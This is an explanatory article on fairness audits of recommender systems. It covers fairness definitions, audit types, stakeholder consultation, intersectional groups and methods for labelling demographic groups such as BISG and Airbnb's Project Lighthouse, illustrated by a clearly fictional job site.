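# Fairness audits of recommender systems: what to check, who should run them, and how to report the results

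## What recommender systems do and what a fairness audit checks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as posts in a social feed, songs in a playlist, jobs on a careers site or results under a search box. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) treats search and recommendation as one class of system, since both match a large collection of items to a person's need and return a ranked list. Few people read such a list to the end, so its order largely determines which songs, sellers or applicants get noticed. A fairness audit uses evidence to judge whether the system's treatment of people meets a stated standard of fairness. Those people may be the ones who read the list or the ones who appear in it.

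### From a stock of items to a list on a screen

Large recommenders tend to work in two passes, because scoring every item in the catalog with a complex model on every visit would take too much computation. A simple ranker first retrieves a pool of candidates, much smaller than the catalog but much larger than the final list. A more complex model then re-orders the pool. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes this design in general terms.

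X, the social network, has published much of the code of one such system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces that code backwards from the finished timeline to its sources. When a user opens the For You page, the software first gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests and interactions find the rest. Other models predict how likely the user is to engage with each post, and the software uses these predictions to rank the posts. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that are flagged as unsafe. Finally, the software adds advertisements. Small settings affect whose posts get attention. For instance, the code by default applies a factor of 0.75 to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which presumably hurts authors with few followers most.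 X can override that value in production, so outsiders cannot tell which value it actually uses.

*Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn's job search, which has the same overall structure but different components. Software converts the job seeker's query into a list of numbers and retrieves postings whose numbers are close to the query's. A small language model then processes the query together with each posting and estimates the probability that they match. It must score 3.15 million postings a second across the site. Finally, an auction layer weighs relevance against engagement and LinkedIn's business objectives.

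The system records what people do with the list, such as clicking, playing, buying or applying, and treats these actions as signs that an item was useful. The next version of the model trains on them. These signs are imperfect because readers won't click on a story if the headline told them enough, and nobody can click on an item they were never shown. A gap in what people see can therefore become a gap in what the model learns, which is called a feedback loop. Some systems use other evidence. LinkedIn's ranking model, for example, learned from relevance grades that a larger language model assigned by following a written product policy. In either case, someone at the company has decided what counts as a good recommendation.

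### Users, providers and the platform

Users are the people who receive recommendations. Providers are the people or firms whose items the system recommends, such as artists, sellers or hotels. The platform is the company that runs the system and usually earns money from matching users with providers. The interests of these three groups overlap a good deal, but not completely.

The interests of a recommender system's users, the businesses it lists and the company that runs it can conflict, as they did at Trivago, a hotel comparison site. Travellers use the site to find a cheap room, hotels want a high place in the list, and Trivago earns commission. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, reports that Australia's competition authority inspected the site's algorithms and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions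 over the cheapest rates available. A traveller who trusted the order could overpay, and a hotel with low prices and a modest commission lost its place to a more expensive one.

The interests of users and providers can also conflict when the platform has no stake in the outcome. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies. They point out that a system which promotes creators from marginalised groups may show users items further from their stated interests. They also cite experiments in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones, even after learning of the bias. A claim that a recommender is fair therefore means little unless it specifies who the system is fair to.

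The same person can be a user in one part of a recommender system and a provider in another. Ferrywork, an invented job-recommendation site whose figures are all fictional, has 200,000 job seekers and 3,000 employers. Each job seeker gets a daily list of ten postings. To make it, the system retrieves 500 postings, scores each by the predicted chance that the job seeker will apply, drops those that have expired and shows the top ten, some of which employers have paid to promote. Recruiters can also search for job seekers and get a ranked list. Job seekers are the users of the daily list and employers are the providers, but in the recruiters' search job seekers are the providers, and they care whether they appear near the top. Ferrywork retrains the models behind both lists every month on recent clicks and applications.

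### When a difference is unfair

Suppose that 12 of every 100 postings Ferrywork shows to men are for management jobs, compared with 8 of every 100 it shows to women. This is a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups. Whether it is unfair is a separate question, but the field's terms often don't distinguish the two. Ekstrand and colleagues reserve "bias" for a systematic deviation from an intended target, which is a fact about a system, and "fairness" for the moral, legal or ethical judgement of how the system treats people. By this definition, some biases are harmless, and designers introduce others on purpose to correct an existing one. Yan and colleagues make much the same distinction, though the engineers they interviewed sometimes said "bias" when they meant unfairness.

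Ferrywork's 12 and 8 could have several causes. Women on the site may search more often for part-time work, which few management postings offer. Recruiters may have passed over women for years, and the model may have learned from those decisions. Or the site may have less data on women's careers and so make worse guesses about them. The numbers would be the same in each case. Even the first explanation leaves room to argue that the gap is unfair, because the shortage of part-time management jobs may itself result from unequal treatment.

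*Fairness in Information Access Systems* explains that American employment law handles this gap between measurement and judgement in stages. Under the "four-fifths rule", a selection procedure raises suspicion if the pass rate of a protected group falls below 80% of the dominant group's rate. Ferrywork's ratio is 8 to 12, or 67%, so it would fail if the rule covered recommended postings. The employer may then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the claimant may show that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. An auditor who has only calculated the ratio therefore has a reason to investigate but has not established discrimination.

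### Groups, individuals and procedures

Group fairness requires that different groups have comparable experiences of a system. It has many precise definitions, and two of the most common can conflict. Statistical parity requires the favourable result to be equally likely in every group, while equality of opportunity requires this only among people who qualify for that result. Suppose 30% of the men on Ferrywork and 20% of the women have managed a team, and the site shows management postings to all of those people and no one else. This satisfies equality of opportunity, because experienced women and men are equally likely to see a posting, but it violates statistical parity, because women overall are less likely than men to see one.

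The choice between them depends on what one believes about the data. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* names two rival assumptions, using terms from the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that recorded experience is a sound guide to ability, so the auditor may condition on it. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups do not differ in the ability that matters, so any recorded gap is a result of discrimination and the system should correct it. An auditor cannot tell which assumption is right from Ferrywork's logs, because the assumptions differ about what happened before the logs were recorded.

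Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. If two people differ by at most a small amount on a measure of relevant similarity, their results may differ by at most another small amount. The definition does not limit how the system treats dissimilar people, so its protection depends on how similarity is measured. If Ferrywork measured similarity by years of unbroken employment, parents who had taken leave would count as different from equally skilled colleagues who had not, and the site could treat those parents worse without violating the definition.

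A recommender system can serve groups about equally well and still serve individuals very unequally. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) had four small language models recommend films, job titles and musical artists to people in public datasets. They scored the quality of each person's list and measured inequality in the scores with the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and values near 1 mean that a few people get almost everything. On the film data they sorted 620 users into 12 groups by gender, age and whether they worked. For one model the index was 0.130 between groups and 0.705 across individuals. Part of that gap comes from averaging, because a group's mean hides differences among its members. The model was also weak. Only about 38% of users got a list of ten films with at least one that matched their later choices, so most people scored zero.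 The 0.705 therefore seems to reflect a service that works for a minority more than it reflects favouritism, and the group figure did not reveal this. On each of the three datasets, the same model was the fairest by the Gini index both between groups and across individuals, so a group-level check may be a sensible way to choose between systems and still not show how unequal the chosen one is.

Both ideas concern outcomes. In another tradition, which Yan and colleagues trace to theories of procedural justice, fairness depends on the process, such as which information the system may use or whether the people it affects had a say in its design. Ferrywork could delete gender from its inputs and declare the procedure fair, but the disparity might well remain because career gaps and past job titles carry much of the same information. Rampisela and colleagues ran each of their models with and without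 three personal attributes in the prompt (including gender and age for films and music). Quality and fairness were mostly about the same either way, except for one model on the music data. Conversely, Ferrywork could equalise its figures by hiding a third of management postings from men, but hardly anyone would call that a fair procedure.

### How an audit differs from a test and from a risk assessment

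Companies routinely test recommenders, either offline on stored data or live on a fraction of their users, and the result is usually an average. LinkedIn's engineers, for example, rate their job search by NDCG@10, a score that rises as relevant postings move towards the top of the first ten. When Behdin and colleagues cut the ranking model from 600 million parameters to 375 million, this score fell by 0.0079, which they considered a marginal loss for the gain in speed. The average is a reasonable measure of performance, but it doesn't show whether the loss was spread evenly across job seekers or concentrated in a few groups. A fairness auditor would calculate the score for each group and check whether the gap between groups exceeds a set limit.

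A measurement becomes an audit when it is compared with that limit or some other criterion. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against articulated expectations, for the sake of accountability, so its review leaves out many academic papers that measured fairness in the abstract. The 2026 book *Auditing AI*, which Guillaud (2026) reviews in *Auditer l'IA*, defines an audit more loosely as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or norms that attach to a system. The DRCF uses the word for almost any assessment of an algorithm, from reading policy documents to inspecting code. It also warns that where no agreed standards exist, an audit can offer advice but not assurance.

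Ferrywork might require that women's share of management postings be at least 80% of men's, unless users' own stated preferences explain the shortfall. The company should write this criterion down before it looks at the numbers, because otherwise it will be strongly tempted to choose a limit that the system already meets.

A risk assessment, by contrast, lists what could go wrong, how badly and for whom, often before any evidence exists. At Ferrywork, it would include the risk that a model trained on past applications might steer women away from management. The auditors would measure the 12 and the 8 and rule on them. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) uses a risk assessment to decide what to audit, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires both from the largest online platforms.

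### Who audits

Writers on auditing agree that it matters who does an audit, but they define the types of auditor in incompatible ways. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the independent firms that examine platforms under the Digital Services Act. Benbouzid and colleagues use "internal" only for members of the audited organisation, so the same firms would be third parties. Bekavac and Mayer use "third-party" for outside researchers who have no access to a system's internal design.

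The plainer names "in-house", "commissioned" and "uninvited" avoid this confusion. The company's own staff carry out an in-house audit, whether they built the system or work on a separate team. (Birhane and colleagues would not count the builders' own check as an audit, because they require auditors to have some distance from the engineering.) In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm, either by choice or because a law or settlement requires it. In an uninvited audit, outsiders work without the company's cooperation. From in-house to uninvited audits, auditors tend to have less access to data but more independence, and much of the disagreement over how far to trust an audit is about this tradeoff.

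### The audit cycle

Benbouzid and colleagues divide an audit into planning, fieldwork and reporting, and hold that for machine learning the process should be continuous. The DRCF gives the reason: an audit describes a system at one moment, and some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, after which earlier results may no longer hold. A regular fairness audit also needs a place for repairs, because each repair changes what the next round has to measure. The full cycle has seven steps:

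1. Choose what to check.
2. Label the people concerned by group.
3. Measure the disparities.
4. Judge them against the criterion.
5. Fix what fails.
6. Repeat the audit.
7. Report the findings and the fixes.

Reporting is the last step in the list, but it is part of every round. The first step produces a fairness category, which states who is affected, what they receive and which groups the auditor will compare. The Ferrywork example so far has only one category, which compares the share of management postings in the daily lists of female and male job seekers. It doesn't cover the recruiters' search or the employers, and it doesn't compare job seekers by age, disability or ethnicity.

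## Choosing which kinds of unfairness to check

An audit finds disparities only in the categories that someone chose to check. Ferrywork could pass its check on management postings every month while its recruiters' search put job seekers over 50 on the third page. But Ferrywork cannot check everything. Two ranked lists, two sides to each list, four kinds of benefit and ten personal attributes already give 160 possible categories, though some make little sense.

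### Six steps to a shortlist

An auditor can narrow these down in six steps, and should write down the answers before looking at any results.

1. Name the decision that the system influences. Ferrywork's daily list affects where job seekers apply, and its search affects whom recruiters contact.
2. List everyone whom a bad ranking could harm, including people who never see it. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, describe Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where a recommender suggests CVs to the agency's recruiters. If it overlooks someone, that person may lose a job, and the company that pays for the search may lose a good candidate.
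3. State what the system distributes, which may be exposure, quality of recommendations, opportunity or portrayal.
4. Choose the groups to compare. Groups that already face discrimination in the same field are an obvious start, but the system may also disadvantage groups of its own making, such as new users or small sellers.
5. Find out which attributes the law protects in this kind of decision, and whether it prescribes an audit.
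6. Rank the candidates by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how much the company can do about it.

A system can distribute one of the four benefits in step 3 fairly and another unfairly. Exposure is the attention an item can expect from its positions in the lists that people see. Quality is how well a list serves its reader, and opportunity is the chance of a result that matters, such as an interview or a loan. Portrayal is how the system presents people, and it can change their chances even when their position stays the same. Kiva, an American nonprofit, runs a site where members of the public lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues report that one Kiva employee expected lenders to prefer a large, clear picture of a smiling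 face. If so, two borrowers in equally good positions could have unequal chances of a loan because of their photos, and an audit of positions alone would miss the difference.

In step 6, Ferrywork might start by ranking four possible problems: women's share of management postings, older job seekers' positions in the recruiters' search, small employers' access to qualified applicants, and postings whose wording puts some people off. The first two can keep someone from getting a job. Kaya and Bogers stress that such harms to job seekers are severe and do not claim that harms to companies are comparable. The daily list also reaches 200,000 people, while the site has only 3,000 employers. Ferrywork controls its own rankings but can do less about the wording, because employers write the postings.

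Auditors can include whatever the law requires, sort the other candidates by severity, and use scale to separate harms of similar severity. This is safer than scoring each candidate on severity, scale and ability to act and multiplying the scores, which could rank a trivial harm to everyone above a grave harm to a few. Ability to act should mostly determine how a company responds to a harm, rather than whether the audit checks for it. Otherwise, a company that had never asked about disability could cite the missing data as a reason never to check.

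### Why the list differs between systems

The same steps lead to quite different lists for four common kinds of recommender.

| | Job recommendation | Music streaming | Social feed | Marketplace that sells its own products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision influenced | Where people apply and whom recruiters contact | What people listen to | Whose posts people read and answer | What people buy, and from whom |
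| Who can be harmed | Job seekers, small employers | Artists, listeners with unusual tastes | Creators, readers, people whom posts describe | Independent sellers, buyers |
| What it distributes | Job opportunities, access to applicants | Exposure and income, quality of recommendations | Exposure (wanted or not), portrayal | Exposure and sales, value for money |
| Groups to compare | Gender, age, ethnicity, disability; employer size | Artists' gender, nationality and popularity | Creators' gender, ethnicity and number of followers | The platform's products and its rivals'; small and large sellers |
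| Main legal duties | Employment discrimination law, and audit rules in some places | Few that are specific to ranking artists | Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms in the EU | Digital Markets Act, for designated platforms in the EU |
| Likely first check | Women's and men's shares of postings for well-paid jobs they qualify for | Female artists' share of recommended streams | Reach of similar posts by creators of different ethnicities | Positions of the platform's products and comparable rivals |

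On the marketplace, the most important comparison may be between the platform's own offers and those of other sellers. An auditor who compared sellers only by gender or nationality would miss self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own offers. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that can draw a platform away from giving independent advice, including making money from its own offers. Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits self-preferencing by "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the EU has designated under the act.

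Music streaming services have fewer legal duties, so the list of checks depends more on what artists and listeners care about. In interviews for *What Is Fair?*, artists raised the advantage of already popular acts, quotas for local music, gender balance and the treatment of new releases. The choice of baseline also matters. *Female Artist Representation in Music Streaming* (2020) found a slightly higher share of female creators in recommended streams than in the music people chose without recommendations. By that comparison the recommender helps women a little, but it would fail a standard of equal shares because women's share was low in both.

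How an audit should treat race depends heavily on the decision in step 1. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites Britain's Equality Act, EU law and American employment law as protections against discrimination by age, gender and race. An employer who asked Ferrywork to hide job seekers of one race would be asking it to take part in illegal discrimination. No comparable law limits a person's reasons for turning down a date. In *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a dating-app user mentions an app for Muslims as an example of serving a preference without doing harm. A job board could not normally let employers filter applicants by religion.

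That freedom belongs to the person choosing a date, not to the company. A dating app sells a service, and the Equality Act covers services too, so a British app could not charge customers more because of their race. Users can also suffer harms they would never take to court. Another of Smith's participants, for example, received a racist message from someone outside the preferences he had set. For a dating app, checking whether the system follows everyone's stated preferences equally well may be better than checking for equal exposure by race. *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness* (2024) takes a similar approach, dividing a dating site's users into three groups by how much of their activity involved the opposite gender and comparing the quality of recommendations between the groups.

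The law also gives auditors a minimum list of what to check, which varies by place and changes over time. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) note in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, while the EU has postponed the relevant requirements for high-risk systems under its AI Act.

### What people said when researchers asked

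An auditor working alone will probably not think of every harm, so several research teams have asked the people concerned. Some of the most detailed work comes from Kiva, where a 2023 study included in Smith's dissertation drew on interviews with 23 employees, from nine teams in five countries, about how they applied fairness in their work. The employees reasoned in four ways. Some judged by consequences and wanted loans to do the most good or to carry the least risk for lenders. Some wanted equal opportunity for borrowers who had been shut out of finance. Others described how lenders decide who deserves a loan, and others discussed Kiva's own duties.

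These views can lead to opposite answers in step 4 about which group is disadvantaged. Kiva wants to reach women because they have less access to finance worldwide, and historically 80% of its loans have gone to them. But several employees said that women on the site are much more likely than men to get funded. Comparing access to finance worldwide suggests promoting women's loans, but comparing funding on the site suggests promoting men's, and the choice between these comparisons can't be made from the data.

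Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues returned to Kiva between December 2024 and June 2025 and ran three workshops with nine employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. Participants considered two scenarios, search results for a new lender and personalised emails to an existing one. They listed what would make each fair, chose the three most important factors and discussed who would gain or lose. Many of their points concerned process and respect as well as outcomes. One participant compared a fair ranking to a farmers' market that moves vendors between stalls so that everyone gets a good place at some point. Another worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided for lenders which loans deserved attention.

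The participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, meaning the number of lenders who become regular users, and the funding rates of loans that were close to expiring or nearly funded. Lender conversion is also an ordinary business metric. Some employees argued that lenders who return bring more money for borrowers, which is plausible, but no borrowers took part, and they might have chosen something else. The researchers say that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that distance, language and ethics made it hard to involve borrowers. The Kiva studies are therefore good evidence of what staff consider fair, but much weaker evidence of what borrowers consider fair.

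Smith's focus groups for a 2024 study included providers. The 13 participants, six content creators and seven dating-app users, met in four online groups. They recalled times when a platform had treated them unfairly and turned these into goals and definitions. Each participant then designed at least one metric, specifying the data it would need and the point at which they would call the system fair. One creator proposed that average exposure for different demographic groups should differ by no more than 5%. Creators mostly complained that too few people saw their work, or that platforms suppressed it without explanation.

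The dating-app users often had the opposite complaint. One woman who wanted to meet women kept receiving likes from men, which wasted her time and theirs, and others described feeling unsafe. A participant suggested that a profile should reach at least 50 to 60% of the people its owner wants to meet. An audit that treated all exposure as a benefit would have counted the unwanted likes in the app's favour. The participants were mostly white women, and all the dating-app users were in their twenties, so other groups may well have different complaints.

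For the hiring study, Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five company representatives. They asked participants to define fairness, then presented hypothetical candidate lists, such as one for a highly paid IT management job with only men near the top. Participants also described their own experiences and explained how they would judge a list of 20 candidates. Most first said that only qualifications should matter. Given a concrete list, they moved towards comparing groups, and many wanted the shortlist to have a similar mix of groups to the pool of qualified people. Kaya and Bogers warn that matching this pool can carry over past discrimination, because women may have had fewer chances to gain the qualifications.

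Their recruitment survey may be as useful to an auditor as the interviews. Of 246 job seekers who answered, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and they most often suspected age as the cause, followed by gender. An audit like Ferrywork's that compared only women and men would leave out the most common complaint. (Seven of the nine job seekers interviewed were men, and most companies declined to take part, so the interviews say little about women's experience or employers' views.)

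In a doctoral project, Wiratama plans to turn such interviews into an audit procedure for music recommenders. *Towards a Stakeholder-Centered Auditing Framework for Assessing Fairness in (Music) Recommender Systems* (Wiratama, 2026) proposes three stages: reviewing the literature and conducting interviews, developing a framework from them, and testing it on scenarios with stakeholders. The proposal covers artists, listeners and streaming services, whose goals may conflict. According to the research group's announcement, *UMAP 2026 Doctoral Consortium Paper Accepted* (2026), the project is motivated by a gap between existing technical metrics and what the people affected understand by fairness. The paper has no results yet.

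People can't complain about a disparity they don't know exists. Very few of the 30 students interviewed for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) had considered fairness to the people whose items a system recommends, although many thought it important after a short discussion. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) found limited awareness of gender disparities among Italian listeners. Consultation is probably more useful if the auditor first explains how the system works and shows people examples.

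### When stakeholders disagree

Stakeholders disagree about what is fair, and one objection to consulting them is that their answers therefore cannot settle what to check. In one of Smith's groups, an illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, but a participant who made such art said a ban would be unfair. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of how people negotiate fairness metrics, some participants rejected equality of opportunity because it ignores people who do not qualify, while others rejected a different metric because it counts those people.

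Luo and colleagues found the same variety when they asked people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. The 26 participants whose answers they analysed chose an average of six attributes each and, between them, 19 of the 20 available. Gender and foreign-worker status got 21 votes each and age got 20, but 15 people also chose whether an applicant had a telephone. Ten reordered their priorities during the session. None chose statistical parity, the measure behind the four-fifths rule, so a company could pass this common legal test and still fail by every participant's standards.

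People can agree to measure something without agreeing on what would be fair. The illustrator and the AI artist could both accept a category that compares the reach of hand-made and AI-generated art, though they would hope for different results. At Kiva, each workshop settled on three indicators even though nobody could say how to combine them. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues see the indicators' purpose as letting staff who represent lenders and staff who represent borrowers discuss the same figure from their own point of view. Some conflicts are also smaller than expected. *How Control and Transparency for Users Could Improve Artist Fairness* (2023) found that some goals of artists and listeners support each other.

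This reply works for choosing the categories, but it doesn't cover how much weight each should get. Voting is a poor way to set the weights because a small group with a severe problem would lose to a large group with a mild one. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues also warn that the most vocal and available people can dominate a consultation. It seems better to let any group add a harm to the list, prevent a majority from removing one, and rank the harms by severity. Someone at the company must still make the final choice, and should record the reasons and who objected.

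Consultation must also continue after the list is complete. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) points out that interviews yield general ideas of fairness, and that participants should stay involved while designers put those ideas into practice. People also don't always act on the values they state. Dinnissen, in *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices and Perceptions*, watched 18 listeners build playlists and found that their choices sometimes conflicted with the fairness values they had expressed.

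### When the objective itself is wrong

Another objection, from Ragnedda and Ruiu, is that an audit that begins after a company has chosen the system's objective may certify an unfair policy. Their main example is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so testing the accuracy of its predictions would have missed the problem.

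The same thing could happen at Ferrywork, which ranks postings by the chance that a job seeker will apply. Suppose that women apply to 3 of every 100 management postings they see and men to 5, and that the model predicts both rates correctly. The site will then show more of these postings to men. But if employers interview 20 of every 100 women who apply and 12 of every 100 men, each posting shown has the same 0.6% chance of leading to an interview for women (3% of 20%) and men (5% of 12%). If the site ranked postings by the chance of an interview instead, these rates would not lead it to favour men. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions were equally accurate for both groups would have passed the system.

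Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every consequential audit also answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The first question would require Ferrywork to explain why it chose applications as its objective, what else it considered, and how well applications represent a good match. An auditor with access to the data can also re-rank a sample of lists under another objective, such as interviews, to see whether the disparity shrinks. That objective needs scrutiny too, because interviews depend on employers who may be prejudiced.

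The remedy is weaker when the auditor has little access or authority. Franck and Peitz note that users and sellers often cannot tell whether a prominent position reflects relevance, payment or a platform's preference for its own products. An outside auditor may therefore find a disparity but be unable to trace it to an objective. An employee may know the objective but be unable to change it because it brings in the company's revenue. The auditor can still report the objective as an assumption, so that readers don't mistake a passed audit for approval of the objective.

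### Groups that intersect

An auditor who checks each group separately can miss unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Staff at Jobindex told Kaya and Bogers that some client companies did not want to hire women with small children, or women of an age to take maternity leave. Suppose that Ferrywork measures how often job seekers appear in the top ten results when recruiters search for people to fill jobs those job seekers qualify for, and that the four groups below are the same size.

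| Appearances per 100 searches | With small children | Without small children | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Men | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Average | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Women and men appear equally often on average, and so do parents and other job seekers. But mothers appear only 71% as often as fathers, which would fall below the four-fifths threshold.

Checking every combination is impractical. Three gender categories, five age bands, six ethnic groups and disability status make 180 groups. Ferrywork's 200,000 job seekers would average about 1,100 per group, but some groups would contain only a few people. If the auditor tested each group with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about nine would appear to be treated unfairly even if the system treated everyone alike. Smaller datasets support fewer groups. Rampisela and colleagues divided 620 film users into 12 groups, which averaged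 about 52 people each.

An auditor can limit the number of combinations by starting with those there is a specific reason to check, such as a complaint, a legal duty or a known practice like the one at Jobindex. Two attributes at a time are usually enough to begin with. The auditor should set a minimum group size in advance but should not merge small groups to reach it, because merging may hide the results for the people who prompted the check. Interviews and reviews of individual cases can cover groups that are too small to measure. The auditor can rotate through other combinations in later rounds. A measure of inequality across individuals, such as the Gini index, may show that some people fare badly even if no chosen group does.

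For its first round, Ferrywork might keep three comparisons: the management postings shown to women and men, the positions of older and younger job seekers in the recruiters' search, and the positions of mothers and fathers in that search. Ferrywork asks people for their gender and age when they register but has never asked whether they have children.

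## Working out which group each person belongs to

Ferrywork cannot compare mothers with fathers until it knows which of its job seekers have children. Other companies lack data for more obvious comparisons. In *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, points out that American lenders other than mortgage lenders generally may not collect their customers' race, even though checking for racial discrimination depends on it.

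A few tests need no group labels. A test for envy-freeness, for example, only checks whether users would be better off with someone else's recommendations. But any comparison between groups needs a label for each person, or at least a probability that they belong to a group. To get these, a company can ask people, consult public records, have outsiders record how people appear, or estimate them from names and addresses.

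### Asking people, checking records and judging by appearance

Asking people is the most direct method, and for attributes such as disability it is often the only one that works, but many people don't answer. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race, and that these members differ systematically from the rest. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected figures showed the right direction of a bias, but their size was hard to calibrate. Ferrywork could instead ask a random sample of 5,000 job seekers whether they have small children, send reminders, and use the gender, age and click data it already has to compare those who answer with those who don't.

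Public voter records are another source. Some American states record race when people register, but the vast majority, including California, do not, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). The records also omit everyone who hasn't registered, and matching them to user accounts by name produces mistakes. They are probably more useful for testing another method than for labelling all of a company's users.

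Perceived labels come from people who look at a photo or a name and record the group they think the person belongs to. Such a label can be the right one for an audit even when it doesn't match the person's identity. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) uses perceived race because discrimination generally results from how one person perceives another. The same reasoning would apply to Ferrywork if recruiters saw photos. However, a stranger's impression would be of little use for checking whether disabled job seekers get worse recommendations.

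### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that an American belongs to each of several racial groups. It came from research on health care, and Meta now uses it in its ad system, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The formula is:

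P(r | s, g) = [P(r | s) × P(g | r)] ÷ [the sum of the same product over all groups]

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population who live in that area. Both come from the census. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The blog post *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (Online College Math Teacher, 2026) applies the method to someone named Johnson in Essex County, New Jersey. The location weights below follow from its published probabilities and show how likely a member of each group is to live in the county, relative to a white person.

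| Group | Probability from surname | Location weight | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.544 | 1.0 | 0.544 | 0.177 |
| Black | 0.344 | 6.6 | 2.270 | 0.739 |
| Hispanic | 0.027 | 2.8 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| Asian | 0.007 | 1.9 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Other | 0.077 | 2.2 | 0.170 | 0.055 |

The surname alone suggests that Johnson is white, but adding the address makes it more likely that Johnson is Black. An auditor can count Johnson's result towards more than one group by using weighted averages, with a weight of 0.739 in the Black average and 0.177 in the white one. To get a group's average, the auditor multiplies each person's result by their probability of belonging to the group, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the probabilities. Osoba and colleagues prefer this to assigning each person to a single group, which introduces more error and would leave LinkedIn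 with a record of each member's supposed race.

BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surname and location are unrelated. This assumption fails wherever relatives with the same name live near each other. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, adjust the estimates with voter lists, which show how common each surname is in each place. For a person called Lee in Spokane County, Washington, where about 2% of residents are Asian, standard BISG gives a 27% probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander and the adjusted version gives 11%, according to the 2025 blog post *all the little decisions we have to make*.

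Accuracy also varies by group. Online College Math Teacher compared BISG estimates with the self-reported race of about 538,000 voters in Lee County, Florida. The most probable group was correct for 88% of them, but labeling every voter white would have been correct for 79%. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.90 for Hispanic voters, 0.82 for white voters, about 0.72 for Black and Asian voters and 0.50 for everyone else. Part of the problem is that the census often undercounts minorities and leaves many of their rarer surnames out of its files (*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, 2024). Few countries outside the United States have comparable tables.

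### Measuring without a lasting record of anyone's race

An audit needs only group-level results, so the company doesn't have to keep a record of each person's group. Airbnb and LinkedIn have published detailed methods for avoiding one.

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, measures whether American guests of different perceived races are equally successful at booking a stay. Basu and colleagues describe the procedure for hosts' acceptances and rejections, using a table of five guests:

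1. Airbnb counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests.
2. Software blurs the counts until each row is identical to at least one other (in practice, the minimum can be higher). Two guests with one acceptance each, but one and two rejections, both get 1.5 rejections. The software drops a guest with 11 acceptances, because nobody else is close.
3. The software replaces account numbers with random ones and encrypts first names and photos so that only an outside research partner can read them.
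4. People at the partner organisation record each guest's perceived race and return the labels without the names or photos.
5. Airbnb joins the labels to the blurred counts. If all the guests in a set of identical rows have the same label, the software changes one at random, so that nobody can infer a guest's label with certainty from the set.
6. Airbnb deletes the files it exchanged with the partner, and deletes the remaining tables after 30 days.

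In simulations, the smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect was up to 20% larger when the data was blurred to protect privacy, though a larger sample could offset this. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups*, a 2022 paper, raises the possibility that repeating the procedure with different data about the same guests could reveal someone's race. Airbnb considered replacing the outside partner with BISG, but early internal research suggested that BISG wasn't accurate enough.

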